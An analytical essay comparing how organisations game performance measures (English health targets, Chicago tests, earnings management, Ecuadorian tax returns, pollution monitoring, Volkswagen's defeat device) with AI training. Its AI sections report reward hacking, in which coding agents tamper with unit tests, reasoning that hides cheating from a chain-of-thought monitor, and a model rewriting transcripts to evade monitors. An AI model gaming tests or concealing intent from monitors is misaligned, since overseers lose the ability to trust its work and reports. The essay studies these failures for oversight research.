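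A target regime is reasonably safe if most people are saints or honest triers and stay that way. Bevan and Hood doubt that they will, because honest managers learn that they lose out when others gain stars by gaming. They compare this to Gresham's law, the principle that bad money drives out good.

When an organisation reports that it has met its target, a controller who does not know the organisation's type cannot tell which of four outcomes has occurred. The names in the table are shorthand for Bevan and Hood's descriptions.

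| Outcome | What has happened | English example |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine success | Performance is good everywhere, measured or not | Shorter emergency waits, if care elsewhere did not suffer |
| Neglect elsewhere | Measured work is good, but unmeasured work has become unacceptably bad | Eye patients who lost their sight waiting for follow-up |
| Hollow success | The figures look fine, but the actions behind them defeat the purpose of the target | Refusing to book appointments more than 48 hours ahead |
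| Concealed failure | The organisation missed the target and manipulated the data to hide it | Ambulance response times altered after the event |

An organisation can also combine several of these, and the English evidence suggests that many did.

### Ambulances and the eighth minute

The eight-minute ambulance target covered "category A" calls, which are for emergencies that may be immediately life-threatening. It had existed since 1996, but in 1999–2000 some English services reached only 40% of these calls in time. Once the target counted towards star ratings, even the worst service reached nearly 70%.

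*Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) compares the four countries of the United Kingdom, which all had the same target. Only England met it. The others missed it by so much that under the English system the government would have publicly named their services as failing. Wales is the fairest comparison because it had the same 2001 deadline as England, while Northern Ireland had four more years and Scotland six. The Welsh result suggests that a target without a public penalty had little effect.

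But the comparison uses reported times, and the penalty that gave English services a reason to drive faster also gave them a reason to misreport. The Commission for Health Improvement, then the health inspectorate, counted calls by response time, minute by minute. Where staff had recorded times honestly, the counts declined unevenly from one minute to the next. Elsewhere they spiked at eight minutes and then dropped sharply, which strongly implies that someone had moved calls from the ninth minute into the eighth. The inspectorate found evidence of such "corrections" in a third of English ambulance services. It could detect them only because it had the full set of times, rather than just the percentage that counted towards the stars.

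Moving calls by one minute probably cannot account for the whole improvement. The worst services gained nearly 30 percentage points, so their ambulances would have had to reach close to a third of serious calls during the ninth minute. But services could also influence the figure in other ways. Some put fewer than 10% of their emergency calls in category A and others more than 50%, and the rules did not make clear when the clock should start. The gains were most likely a mixture of real improvement and concealed failure, and nobody can now work out the proportions from the reported percentage.

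An independent survey provided a second source on emergency department waits by asking patients how long they had waited. In 2002–03, most hospital trusts officially met a standard of seeing 90% of patients within four hours, but only 69% of surveyed patients said they had been seen that quickly. Two years later, the official figure was 96% and the survey figure was 77%. Patients may misremember a wait, but unlike the trusts, they had no star rating to protect. The eight-point rise in the survey figure suggests some real progress, but it was still 19 points below the official figure.

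Some of that progress may also have been temporary or left other patients worse off. Doctors reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring emergency waits. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours of entry, which could leave no ambulance free for the next emergency. Others put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds to meet a requirement that each admitted patient get a bed within 12 hours.

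Estimates of how many organisations gamed their targets vary widely. Auditors who spot-checked 41 trusts in 2002 found reporting errors at 19 but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three, or about 7%. The ambulance study gives the highest estimate, 33%. These figures come from scattered inquiries into different targets, so they do not establish an overall rate, but they show that ordinary error was common and that a wrong figure is weak evidence of dishonesty.

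### A second test in Chicago

Schools can check a suspicious result more directly than an ambulance service can, because pupils can sit another test. In the mid-1990s, Chicago's public schools began using scores on a multiple-choice test to decide which pupils had to repeat a year and which schools to put on probation. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for signs that teachers had altered the answer sheets, searching for classrooms where scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and where the answers formed unlikely patterns, such as the same run of correct answers on many pupils' sheets. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms each year.

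The school system later retested some classrooms under closer control. Scores fell sharply in classrooms that Jacob and Levitt's method had marked as suspicious, but held up in those that had made large gains without suspicious answers, so the method was distinguishing altered answer sheets from good teaching.

Scores can also mislead when nobody alters the answer sheets. Jacob's *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005) found that Chicago's scores rose sharply after the new policy, but younger pupils did no better on a separate, low-stakes state test. The pattern of answers suggested that pupils had become better at the particular test and were trying harder on it. An auditor looking for forgery in these classrooms would have found nothing wrong. This is much closer to hollow success than to concealed failure, and only a different test could reveal it.

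### A penalty on a coding agent's reasoning

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI ran a comparable test on AI systems, with their own version of a second exam. They began with monitoring alone. An advanced reasoning model was learning to write software by reinforcement learning, and was rewarded when its code passed automatic checks called unit tests. During training it found two general ways to pass without doing the work. The researchers had GPT-4o, a less capable model, look for this kind of cheating. It caught 95% of the cases when it could read the chain of thought, but only 60% when it had just the model's actions and outputs. Developers fixed the flaws that allowed both exploits, which quickly became rare.

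Because the monitor worked so well, Baker and colleagues tried making its verdict part of the reward for a less advanced model. They deliberately made it possible for the agent to edit the tests in its programming tasks, although its instructions prohibited this. After each attempt, a program undid any changes to the tests and ran them again. If the code passed the edited tests but failed the originals, the attempt counted as cheating. This measured conduct independently of the monitor.

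They first trained an agent with a reward for passing the tests and no penalty on its reasoning. It cheated more as training went on, but its chain of thought described the cheating openly. By halfway through training, a GPT-4o monitor that read only the chain of thought caught almost every case.

A second agent earned the reward only if the tests passed and the monitor raised no flag. This rule stayed the same throughout, so stronger pressure here means more training under it. The penalty was a clear improvement under weaker pressure, when the agent produced more genuine solutions than the unpenalised one and cheated no more often.

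With more training, the penalised agent continued to solve more tasks honestly and cheat less overall than the unpenalised agent. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor now caught almost none of it. The agent would write reasoning that looked like ordinary work on the problem, then tamper with a test.

| | No penalty on reasoning | Penalty, early in training | Penalty, late in training |
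|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine solutions | Baseline | More than baseline | More than baseline |
| Cheating | Rises steadily | No more than baseline | Less than baseline, but still significant |
| Cheating that the monitor catches | Nearly all by midway | Falling as training continues | Almost none |

The fall in flags came partly from better conduct and partly from cheating that the monitor missed. An overseer who saw only the flags would have wrongly concluded that the penalty had almost eliminated cheating. The health service's ambulance figures probably overstated a real improvement in the same way, though this comparison is an inference.

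Baker and colleagues also tried using the monitor as a filter. Each agent attempted a task until the monitor accepted a solution, up to a limit of 32 attempts. Early in training, few of either agent's accepted solutions involved cheating. About a quarter of the way through, cheating began to rise quickly among the penalised agent's accepted solutions but stayed low among the unpenalised agent's. By halfway through, the monitor often rejected all 32 of the unpenalised agent's attempts. This made the unpenalised agent look far worse than the penalised one, but an overseer could rely much more on the solutions the monitor did accept from it.

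Neither agent fits neatly into Bevan and Hood's types. The unpenalised one gamed its tests, as a reactive gamer would, but disclosed the gaming in its reasoning as freely as a saint would. Health service managers who cheated had usually thought about who would read the record. The agent had no such history when training began, because no reward had yet depended on its reasoning. Gresham's law describes honest people gradually learning that honesty puts them at a disadvantage, and reinforcement learning can produce a similar change.

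The experiment probably exaggerates how easily an agent could escape a well-designed monitor. This monitor could not see the agent's actions, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that it would have caught such simple cheating if it could. More elaborate cheating might also require the agent to write out its plan. However, the check on conduct recognised only tampering with tests, so if the penalised agent had learned other ways to cheat, the real improvement would be smaller than it appears. Most tasks also have no separate built-in check on conduct, so developers would not know when the useful early period had ended.

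### Google's accidental penalty

Developers have since applied similar pressure by mistake. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) described a small training run, separate from its released models, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, present the accident as a reason for Google's policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

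Cheng (2026) quotes the main results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of training, shortcut language became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These percentages measure different things, but a rough calculation can put them on one scale if we assume that the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the features that indicate them.

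| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled. Shortcuts had increased, but an overseer who counted suspicious words would have reported a 61% improvement, and one who counted shortcuts mentioned anywhere in the reasoning would have reported an improvement of about 10%.

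This is closest to concealed failure, without the better conduct that accompanied it in OpenAI's experiment. Bevan and Hood describe someone deliberately manipulating the data, however, and these figures can be explained without that. Training could have favoured reasoning that left out the penalised words. The model also still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning had become a much less reliable guide to its conduct but remained useful.

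Google also did a comparison run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the change in what the model wrote. It is less clear that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, because OpenAI's unpenalised agent also cheated more as its training continued.

### Other exposures, with no visible effect

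In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the code that calculates rewards access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of episodes, or attempts at a task, during Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its screen, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the final model's reasoning, but thinks it plausibly affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing things down.

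*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026), a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, lists two other incidents, a separate error in Opus 4.6 and an earlier exposure in Claude Opus 4, which apparently arose from unclear priorities within the company. The post suggests that someone reading 100 random samples of what the reward code received would probably have found the larger error. That error affected 8% of episodes, so the chance that 100 independent samples would include at least one affected episode is over 99.9%. The Opus 4.6 error affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, so the same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it.

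Showing a model's reasoning to a grader puts pressure on that reasoning only if it affects the score. One reader of the post objected that in office tasks or computer use, the grader has only to check whether the model finished the job, so the reasoning should make no difference. Another replied that a grading model that reads a stated plan to cheat will tend to mark it down, even if its instructions concern only the result. Anthropic has confirmed that preference models, a kind of reward model, saw the reasoning in some cases, which gives the second reader's view some support.

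Anthropic also tested its training monitors by having Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts to disguise cheating that the monitors reliably caught. A single attempt lowered detection rates by between 1% and 60%, but every type of cheating tested would still have registered as a severe problem. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could read the monitor's explanations, about 40% of the types fell below that level. Anthropic considers this harder test unrealistic because it does not train models against these monitors. But the results, like those of OpenAI's experiment, suggest that a monitor that withstands light attempts at disguise can still fail when the model keeps revising in response to feedback.

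OpenAI has also accidentally let graders see the chain of thought in parts of several past training runs, despite its commitment not to put direct pressure on its frontier models' reasoning. It found these cases with a detection system it had built. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader handled 1.5% of the attempts. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026) examines the company's evidence that the accidents did little harm.

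OpenAI had compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not, and found no easily measurable difference in the rewards they gave. Its monitorability score also stayed fairly constant through the affected training. The company repeated the training for a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and again found no effect on the score. Redwood's reviewer said this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had raised.

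The remaining concern is rare statements. Suppose that in one affected attempt in a thousand, the model's reasoning mentioned a goal of gaining power, and the grader lowered the score only then. Training could teach the model to omit such statements without changing anything else, and the monitorability score would stay the same. The reviewer put the chance that the accident had suppressed such evidence at perhaps 3%. OpenAI's comparison of graders could not rule this out. The reviewer estimated that even a 1% rate of disagreement caused by seeing the reasoning might have gone unnoticed.

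Small effects on each score could still add up over a long training run. OpenAI ran further experiments, nearly all with more affected attempts than any released model had. The properties of reasoning it measured did not change substantially. But training may alter some properties faster than others, and these experiments did not test whether a model stops making rare admissions about its own aims.

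Anthropic's later models allow a rough comparison of different levels of exposure. According to readers' comments on Redwood's post about the company, the problem affected 7.8% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.7 and far fewer for Opus 4.8. The two models did not differ significantly in how often they completed a forbidden side task unnoticed, or in tests of how well a monitor could follow their reasoning, though other differences between them could have hidden an effect. For now, the evidence from these accidents suggests little or no decoupling in what the companies measured. It is not enough to assign any of the models firmly to one of the four outcomes, because nobody has an independent count of the misconduct that their reasoning might have left out.

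## Does misreporting move to the places that auditors cannot check?

Auditors and tax offices check some parts of a company's accounts much more closely than others. When they tighten one check, misreporting may decline or move to a part that is harder to check. Accounting is a good place to measure this movement, called displacement, because a false figure usually affects another line or another year's accounts.

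### How managers move profit between years

A company's profit for a year differs from its cash flow because of adjustments called accruals. If a shop delivers a sofa in December and the customer pays in February, the shop counts the sale in December. It also estimates how many customers who bought on credit will never pay. Accruals usually make profit a better guide to the year's business than cash flow, but many of them are estimates, and a manager who wants a higher profit can choose more optimistic ones.

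The extra profit is subtracted from a later year's profit. *Distinguishing accruals-based from real-based earnings management* (Gerakos, Rabe and Resutek, 2025) gives the example of a firm that deliberately understates its bad debts by $10. This year's profit is $10 too high, and when the customers fail to pay next year, that year's profit is $10 too low.

Managers can also raise profit by changing the business itself. If a firm cuts its advertising by $100, this year's profit rises by $100 and the accounts record the change accurately. But if the original budget was right, the firm will lose more than $100 in later sales ($110 in one of Gerakos and colleagues' illustrations). Researchers call this real earnings management, as opposed to accrual earnings management, which changes only the estimates.

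Some real earnings management is harder to recognise. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of $1 million a year and can sell 10,000 units. If it makes 10,000, each unit is assigned $100 of the fixed costs. If it makes 12,500, each is assigned $80, so the firm charges $200,000 less against this year's profit. The other $200,000 is included in the recorded value of the 2,500 unsold units, all of which an auditor counting the stock will find in the warehouse.

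### The gap below zero

If nobody managed earnings, a chart of thousands of companies' profits should be fairly smooth around zero, with about as many tiny losses as tiny profits. Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, found unusually few small losses and unusually many small profits. They also found unusually few small decreases from the previous year's profit and unusually many small increases. They concluded that managers who were about to miss one of these marks often raised reported profit enough to reach it.

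Like the spike in English ambulance response times at eight minutes, the pattern indicates that some organisations adjusted their figures, but not which ones. It also doesn't show whether they used accruals or real business decisions, because both change the final profit.

Two accounting researchers, Cindy Durtschi and Peter Easton, argued that the gap came from how earlier researchers handled the data. Those researchers usually divided each company's profit by its size, often measured by market value. Investors tend to value loss-making companies less, so dividing a small loss by a low market value makes it look larger and can move it away from zero. When Durtschi and Easton charted profits without this adjustment, the gap disappeared.

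Burgstahler and Chuk (2015) reply in *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?* that the gap exists but the unadjusted charts hide it. A chart in plain dollars uses the same interval for every company, although the median company was worth nearly $2 billion in the largest quarter of companies and only $7.5 million in the smallest. A large company can shift its profit by far more than a small one, so no single interval suits both, and the smallest companies dominate the count near zero. When they widened the intervals in proportion to company size, the gap was statistically significant in every quarter except the smallest, where the evidence was inconclusive.

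A change in the law provided better evidence against a purely statistical explanation. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the United States passed in July 2002 after a series of accounting scandals, made senior executives certify their companies' accounts and set up a board to oversee auditors. Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson (2015), in *Evidence that the zero-earnings discontinuity has disappeared*, found that the gap vanished soon afterwards and had not come back. If the researchers' methods alone had produced the gap, it should not have vanished after the law changed. However, Chardonnens and Wallmeier (2024) found that the gap remained in Europe after the European Union adopted comparable rules in 2006, so such reforms do not always remove it.

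Auditors must examine an American company's annual accounts, but its quarterly accounts may go unaudited. *Prevalence of the Zero-Earnings Discontinuity in Quarterly Reported Earnings* (2025) reports that the quarterly gap shrank less than the annual one after the Act and is still there. This is evidence that misreporting lasts longer where checks are weak, but it does not establish that misreporting moved there, because the quarterly gap was already larger before 2002.

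The disappearance of the annual gap also does not prove that companies stopped managing their earnings. *Earnings management in the aftermath of the zero-earnings discontinuity disappearance* examines American companies from 2002 to 2011 and finds signs that both those with small losses and those with small profits inflated their earnings, through accruals and business decisions. A gap appears only when the companies that inflate their earnings end up on one side of zero.

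### What finance executives say they would do

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2004), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives, most of them in late 2003, and interviewed another 20. They asked what the executives would do if their company was about to miss an earnings target. Eighty per cent said they would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55.3% would delay a new project even if this meant a small sacrifice in value.

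The executives also considered a hypothetical project that was clearly worth doing, since it would return 16% at a company whose capital cost 12%. But it would reduce the quarter's earnings by ten cents a share. On average, the executives put the chance that the company would take the project at 80% if it could still meet analysts' forecasts, and at 59% if taking the project meant missing the forecast by ten cents.

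Few of the executives said they would draw on reserves or postpone an accounting charge. One finance chief explained that auditors can second-guess a company's accounting policies but cannot readily challenge decisions made in the ordinary course of business. A manager might therefore prefer to cut a maintenance budget rather than adjust an estimate. In the interviews, one executive described years of "band aid" repairs to a plant that would have been cheaper to refurbish all at once.

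The survey is better evidence about real business decisions than about accruals. Executives had little reason to say falsely that they would damage their own companies, so the 80% figure may be too low. But after the scandals they had strong reason to deny manipulating the accounts, even anonymously. Only about one in ten recipients responded, and Graham and colleagues had no earlier survey for comparison, so they could not establish that executives had changed their methods.

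### Did managers change their methods after 2002?

In *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, Cohen, Dey and Lys (2007) looked for such a change in the accounts of 8,157 American companies between 1987 and 2005. Nobody can observe earnings management directly, so they estimated what a company's accruals would normally be, given its industry, the year, its sales growth and its property and equipment. They treated any difference from that estimate as discretionary. For real earnings management, they made similar estimates of normal cash flow, production costs and discretionary spending.

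By these measures, accrual earnings management rose steadily from 1987, peaked during the scandals of 2000 and 2001, and fell significantly after the Act. Real earnings management declined before the Act and increased significantly after it. Companies that only just reached an earnings target after the Act also used accruals less and real decisions more than similar companies had before it. Cohen and colleagues suggest that companies switched to methods that were harder to detect, though more costly to shareholders. They also point out that bad publicity from the scandals, rather than the Act, could have caused the change.

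The measures are crude, because an honest company in an unusual year can have a large remainder that a researcher will count as manipulation. When Cohen and colleagues examined 12 companies with very high discretionary accruals, more than half had large write-downs and restructuring charges, and the others had mergers or fast growth in unpaid bills and inventory. Gerakos and colleagues describe a broader objection from the accounting scholar Ray Ball, who finds it implausible that academics can detect manipulation that auditors miss, since auditors have much better information.

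Later tests of the switch disagree. In *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020) support many of Cohen and colleagues' conclusions. But they find that the trends depend on some choices of method, and that companies substituted one kind of manipulation for the other less after the Act than before. In *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods*, Espahbodi, Espahbodi, John and colleagues (2021) find no switch. In their data, which run to 2018, real earnings management fell and stayed lower, while accrual earnings management fell for a few years and then returned to its old level.

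Much of this disagreement comes from five control variables. Espahbodi and colleagues added measures such as company size, growth and past profitability to their estimates of normal behaviour, because normal spending differs between a young technology company and an old manufacturer. When they removed these controls, most signs of real earnings management rose after the Act, as the earlier research had found. They acknowledge that the controls may remove some genuine manipulation along with the noise. The switch after 2002 is therefore plausible, and the executives' answers support it, but it is much less certain than its frequent use as an example of displacement suggests.

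If the switch did happen, closer checks would have made companies' reports more truthful but led the companies to behave worse. A company that cuts useful research to meet its target, for example, may publish entirely accurate accounts.

### A corrected tax return in Ecuador

Taxes in Ecuador provide a cleaner test, because companies there could change what they reported but not what they had sold or spent. In 2011 and 2012 the tax authority sent companies almost 8,000 notices about returns they had filed for earlier years. It had compared each company's declared revenue with other records, such as its customers' lists of purchases and its credit card sales, and found that the company had declared too little.

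Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, tracked the companies' responses. Most did nothing, and between 11% and 19% filed an amended return, depending on the year. Some notices never arrived. Detecting a false report also had little effect on companies that expected no penalty. Under Ecuadorian law, the authority could prosecute a company for ignoring a notice only if someone had delivered it by hand, which the authority could not afford to do on this scale.

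Companies that did respond apparently corrected about as much as they thought the authority could see. For two of the three tax years, the notice stated the revenue the authority had calculated. More than a third of the companies that amended these returns declared exactly that amount, and those that raised their declared revenue did so by 93 cents for each dollar of the discrepancy. For the other year, the notice said only that there was a discrepancy, and companies raised their declared revenue by 36 cents per dollar.

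But for every extra dollar of revenue, the companies also declared an extra 96 cents of costs, which left little extra tax to collect. In the sample notice that Carrillo and colleagues reproduce, declared revenue is $190,500 and calculated revenue is $255,300, a difference of $64,800. The table uses these figures to illustrate the effect on tax. Its original costs are invented, and its last column applies the average increase in costs. Ecuadorian companies had to give 15% of their profit to employees and pay 25% tax on the rest.

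| | Original return | Revenue corrected, costs unchanged | Revenue corrected, costs raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $190,500 | $255,300 | $255,300 |
| Costs | $180,500 | $180,500 | $242,708 |
| Profit | $10,000 | $74,800 | $12,592 |
| Employees' share | $1,500 | $11,220 | $1,889 |
| Tax | $2,125 | $15,895 | $2,676 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 5.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |

The revenue line is now correct as far as the authority can tell, but the tax has risen by only $551 instead of $13,770. The bottom row helps explain why a company might take this risk. Tax officials told Carrillo and colleagues that they used a company's profit rate to decide whom to audit, and many company owners and accountants said they paid close attention to it. The amended return has almost the same profit rate as the original, so its profit rate would attract little more suspicion.

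Some of the added costs could have been genuine. A company that forgot to declare part of its business might have left out both the sales and the expenses. Companies also sometimes hide real costs to look small, and about a quarter of all returns declared lower costs than other companies' records implied. But 28% of the companies that received notices had originally declared no revenue, which is hard to do by mistake. If companies had simply overlooked some transactions, one would also expect the profit rate on the newly declared business to be related to the rate on the original return, and it was not. The cost line that companies raised most often was "Other Administrative Costs", which is much harder to verify than spending on materials. Carrillo and colleagues conclude that at least some of the extra costs were probably fake, although nobody knows what share.

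### When pressure moves a problem and when it reduces it

The usual prediction is that pressure on one line will move misreporting to the cheapest line that is harder to verify. A simple model shows that this need not happen. Suppose a company can hide profit by leaving out an amount of revenue *u* or by inventing an amount of costs *v*. The risk and trouble of doing so are ½*au*² for revenue and ½*bv*² for costs, where a higher *a* or *b* means closer checks. If the company is determined to hide $100 in total, it does best when the last dollar is equally risky on both lines:

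*au* = *bv*, with *u* + *v* = 100

When *a* and *b* are both 1, the company hides $50 of revenue and invents $50 of costs. If the tax authority checks revenue much more closely, raising *a* to 9, the company hides $10 of revenue and invents $90 of costs. An official who looked only at revenue would report that misreporting had fallen by 80%, but the company would still be hiding $100 of profit.

Now suppose the company has no fixed total to hide and hides each dollar only if the gain exceeds the risk. If each dollar hidden brings a gain of 50 on the same scale, the company chooses *u* = 50/*a* and *v* = 50/*b*. It starts with $50 on each line, as before. When *a* rises to 9, hidden revenue falls to about $5.60 and invented costs stay at $50, so total misreporting falls by 44% and none of it moves to the cost line.

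Displacement therefore depends on what links the two lines. The strongest link is a target for the total, which both accounting examples have. A company that needs to match last year's profit has to find a certain sum somewhere, and an Ecuadorian company that wants a low tax bill and a profit rate that doesn't look suspicious knows roughly what profit to declare. The 96-cent response is close to what a fixed total would produce. The link is weaker in Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model, where doing less of one task makes it easier to do more of the other.

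The easiest way to manage profits also depends on circumstances. Gerakos and colleagues estimated what mix of accruals and real decisions would best explain the later earnings of companies suspected of managing their profits. The annual data fitted a mix of 65% accruals and 35% real decisions, but the quarterly data fitted accruals alone. They think this is because managers have little time to change operations in the last weeks of a quarter but can still change an accounting estimate.

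### Testing the prediction on penalised reasoning

Applying this model to AI is an inference, but reinforcement learning often has something like a fixed total. In OpenAI's experiment with a coding agent, as long as nobody penalised the agent's reasoning, it could earn the same reward by solving the task honestly, by cheating and saying so in its reasoning, or by cheating without saying so. The penalty removed the reward for cheating openly whenever the monitor noticed it, but the agent could still earn the reward in the other two ways.

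Whether honest solutions or silent cheating replaces open cheating should then depend on which the agent finds more often during training. On tasks the agent can solve, honest solutions may be easier to find. On tasks it can't solve, only silent cheating can earn the reward, so the shift from open to silent cheating should be greatest there. The overall result fits this account, since training produced more honest solutions but also cheating that the monitor missed.

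The prediction is also roughly right about where misreporting moves. In Ecuador, the false costs moved to a line that was hard for anyone to verify. The agent, by contrast, kept cheating in its actions, which this monitor could not see but a simple check could expose. An overseer who can also read the agent's actions can therefore solve much of the problem.

Google's accidental penalty fits the model less well. Silent shortcuts seem to have increased by much more than open ones decreased, so the total apparently did not stay fixed, and displacement can explain only part of the increase. The accidental exposures at Anthropic and OpenAI had little measurable effect, perhaps because they put too little pressure on the reasoning to move misreporting elsewhere.

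The prediction helps less in practice with AI than with taxes. A tax inspector can list the lines on a return, judge which are hardest to verify and look there first. Company accountants make the same judgement, so the inspector has a good chance of looking in the right place. Training a model reinforces whatever behaviour earns the reward, and nobody has a complete list of the places misconduct could move to. A network's activations, for instance, are not labelled as the lines on a tax return are.

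### Records that tie one line to another

Double-entry bookkeeping gives accountants a further advantage because it records every transaction in at least two places. When a company sells goods on credit for $1,000, it records $1,000 of revenue and $1,000 that the customer owes. A manager who invents the sale also has to invent the debt. No customer will pay it, so it will stay in the accounts until an auditor asks about it or the company writes it off. Accrual manipulation reverses for much the same reason, since the company eventually has to correct its estimates to match the cash it received.

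Double-entry bookkeeping cannot expose every lie, because a manager can make two false entries that agree. Records kept by other people make this kind of lie much harder. In Ecuador, a business could deduct its purchases from its tax only by listing each supplier and the amount paid. Customers therefore had a reason to record sales that the supplier might prefer to hide, and the supplier could not change the customers' lists.

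But these records covered only some transactions. Cash sales to ordinary shoppers usually left no record, so a company's true revenue could be higher than the authority's figure. The authority could use suppliers' records to detect when a company had declared too little in costs, but not too much, because the extra costs might have come from suppliers outside the system. Companies could therefore match the authority's revenue figure and still declare nearly any level of costs, unless the authority paid for a full audit.

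An AI agent's actions can have records of this kind. The agent's computer can log which files it changed, and a developer can rerun the original tests, as OpenAI did. The agent's written reasoning has no such record to check it against. The reasoning doesn't have to account for the answer, and a model can leave a plan out of it without changing anything else to compensate. In Ecuador, firms offset the missing revenue with suspicious costs, which a determined auditor could at least investigate.

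The closest equivalent is that a reasoning model has to write down intermediate results when a problem is long enough, so a long plan should leave some trace in the text. But a reader might not recognise that trace.

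## Does good conduct last only while the inspector is present?

People can move misconduct to another day as well as to another line of the accounts. A restaurant owner who knows when the health inspector is coming can clean the kitchen that morning and let it get dirty again afterwards. The inspector's report will be accurate, but it will describe an unusual day. A second inspector visiting the same morning could expose a colleague who had been bribed to call a dirty kitchen clean, but would agree with the accurate report. Only an unexpected visit would reveal how the kitchen usually looks.

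### Air monitors that ran one day in six

The United States limits particulate matter, such as fine dust and soot, in each county's air. Most monitors draw air through a filter, which staff collect and analyse. An official estimate from 1993 put the yearly cost of a site at about $41,000 for daily sampling and $21,000 for sampling every sixth day. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let many sites use the cheaper schedule. It published the dates in advance, and used a fixed cycle because random days would have cost more to administer. Counties that exceeded the limits faced stricter rules for their factories and could lose highway funding.

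Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, compared the monitoring schedule with readings from a NASA satellite that estimates the particles in the air from their effect on sunlight. The satellite took readings whether or not the monitor on the ground was running. Across 1,193 sites between 2001 and 2013, pollution was steady over the five unmonitored days and dropped on the sixth. On average, it was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the gap between weekdays and weekends.

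Hardly anything else that affects the air follows a six-day cycle, so the schedule is the likely cause. The gap did not appear at sites that sampled daily, or at more than 800 sites, mostly on the six-day schedule, that measured pollutants with no legal limit. When a six-day monitor closed, pollution rose on the days it would have sampled and changed little on the others. This suggests that people had been cutting pollution on monitored days rather than postponing it, so the gap was not displacement of the kind seen in the accounting examples.

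The gap was also larger when more was at stake. It exceeded 7% when the previous month's particle level had been above the annual limit, and it was close to zero when that level had been well below the limit. If pollution at ground level varied by the same 7%, a county whose monitor recorded an average of 15.0 micrograms per cubic metre, exactly the annual limit, would actually have averaged about 15.9, even though the filter had measured correctly every time.

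Zou suspects that local governments helped to coordinate the cuts, because factories would not usually have the previous month's readings. When cities forecast bad air, they can issue warnings asking people to drive less and save energy. They were 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. The extra warnings make up only about 100 of the 6,232 in the data, so they are evidence of intent but don't explain the whole gap. At sites that sampled every third day, the gap was under 0.3% and not statistically significant, although Zou found signs of gaming at some of those sites too.

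An agency that runs its own pollution monitors can also get a favourable record by switching them off on the dirtiest days, even if every reading it records is accurate. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 American monitors and found clusters of apparently strategic shutdowns in 14 metropolitan areas.

### A car built to detect its test

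Carmakers must certify that a vehicle meets emission limits before they can sell it in the United States. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes software that Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche installed in certain diesel cars from the 2009 model year onwards. The software detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test and turned on the full emissions controls only then. Regulators call such software a defeat device. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit. Yacobucci (2015), writing for the US Congress a week after the EPA accused the company, reported emissions of 10 to 40 times the limit in nearly half a million cars. He also noted that Volkswagen had admitted installing the software.

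A more precise laboratory instrument would only have confirmed that the cars were clean under test. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University worked with the International Council on Clean Transportation to measure emissions from cars in use on the road. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, they found raised emissions both in older cars and in newer ones that used a different technology to control nitrogen oxides. This made a single faulty part an unlikely explanation. Their results led American regulators to investigate and eventually to find the software.

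Counties reduced pollution slightly on monitored days, mainly when they were close to a limit. Volkswagen's software changed the cars' emissions far more, and at every test, without anyone having to decide each time whether it was worthwhile.

### What automation revealed in China

Better recording equipment can expose a false report, though it would not have caught Volkswagen. Chinese cities used to report their own air pollution to the central government, which began automating the monitoring in 2014. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the research, economists used news reports to find the exact date of the change in 123 cities with 654 monitoring stations. They then compared the figures from just before and after.

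Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* that when cities switched to automated monitoring, reported concentrations of PM10, a standard measure of particulate matter, rose immediately by 35% and stayed higher. The air is very unlikely to have become 35% dirtier in so many cities on the days their equipment changed. If the automated figures were right, the earlier ones had been about 26% too low. Online searches for face masks and air filters also increased, which suggests that the old figures had misled residents as well as the government.

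Automating the monitors did not remove the reason to want low pollution readings. Contractors operate the new stations, and *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a later study of the Chinese system, found that pollution dropped noticeably around the time a city signed other contracts with the firm that runs its monitors.

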